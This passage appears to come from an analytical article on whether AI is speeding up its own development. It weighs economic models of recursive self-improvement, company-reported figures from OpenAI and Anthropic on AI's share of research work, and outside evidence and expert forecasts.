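An average of 9% is also consistent with a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the average over those 8 would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be increasing. Two of them wrote in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

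Their model also shows how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of 10 makes training 1.8× as efficient overall, and cutting it by a factor of 100 makes training only 1.98× as efficient. The overall gain cannot exceed 2× unless the other step also improves. On a chart, this would look like a burst of super-exponential growth followed by a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. For the same reason, AI could speed up its own development without improving as quickly at other work.

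Economic growth could strengthen the loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This makes acceleration possible even if software improvements alone could not sustain it. However, building data centres takes much longer than copying a better algorithm.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models help with research. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and many measure how much researchers use AI rather than how much faster research goes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would use around $150,000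 of AI in a year of 250 working days. Researchers presumably find the help valuable, but the chart doesn't show what they produced with it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to measuring output. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that the company's engineers merged about 8× as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But models may write longer code than people do, and more code does not necessarily mean better AI. The document also compares research decisions made by Anthropic's models with those made by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

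Anthropic's automation index covers a wider range of work. According to Tadepalli, the company listed 378 categories of research and development work, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot check them because it has published only overall shares.

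If the 26% figure is correct and AI could do that share of tasks entirely by itself, Tadepalli's ceiling would limit the rise in research effort to a factor of 1.4 with σ = 0 and 2.2 with σ = 0.61. Claude still works under human supervision, so the true gain from these tasks is probably smaller. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years is near the top of this range. That speed is possible if AI also helps a good deal with the tasks that people still lead, or if the automated share has risen since August.

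The outside evidence is less striking. METR estimated that human contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement in training speed. By then, AI agents had made only small contributions to the competition, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Ramez Naam cites the slow growth of the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks as evidence against rapid acceleration. The best score on the capability index also rose at a steady rate until September 2026, although any speed-up in research during the summer would take months to appear in released models.

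Efficiency can improve at a steady rate even when AI contributes substantially. In the research equation, constant growth requires research effort to grow exponentially, and AI can supply part of that growth. If a company's staff growth slowed from 2.4× to 1.5× a year, but AI multiplied each researcher's productivity by 1.6 every year, total effort would still grow 2.4× a year. Efficiency would keep improving at the old rate, with AI accounting for more than half of the growth in effort.

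In a METR survey in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training efficiency improves, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
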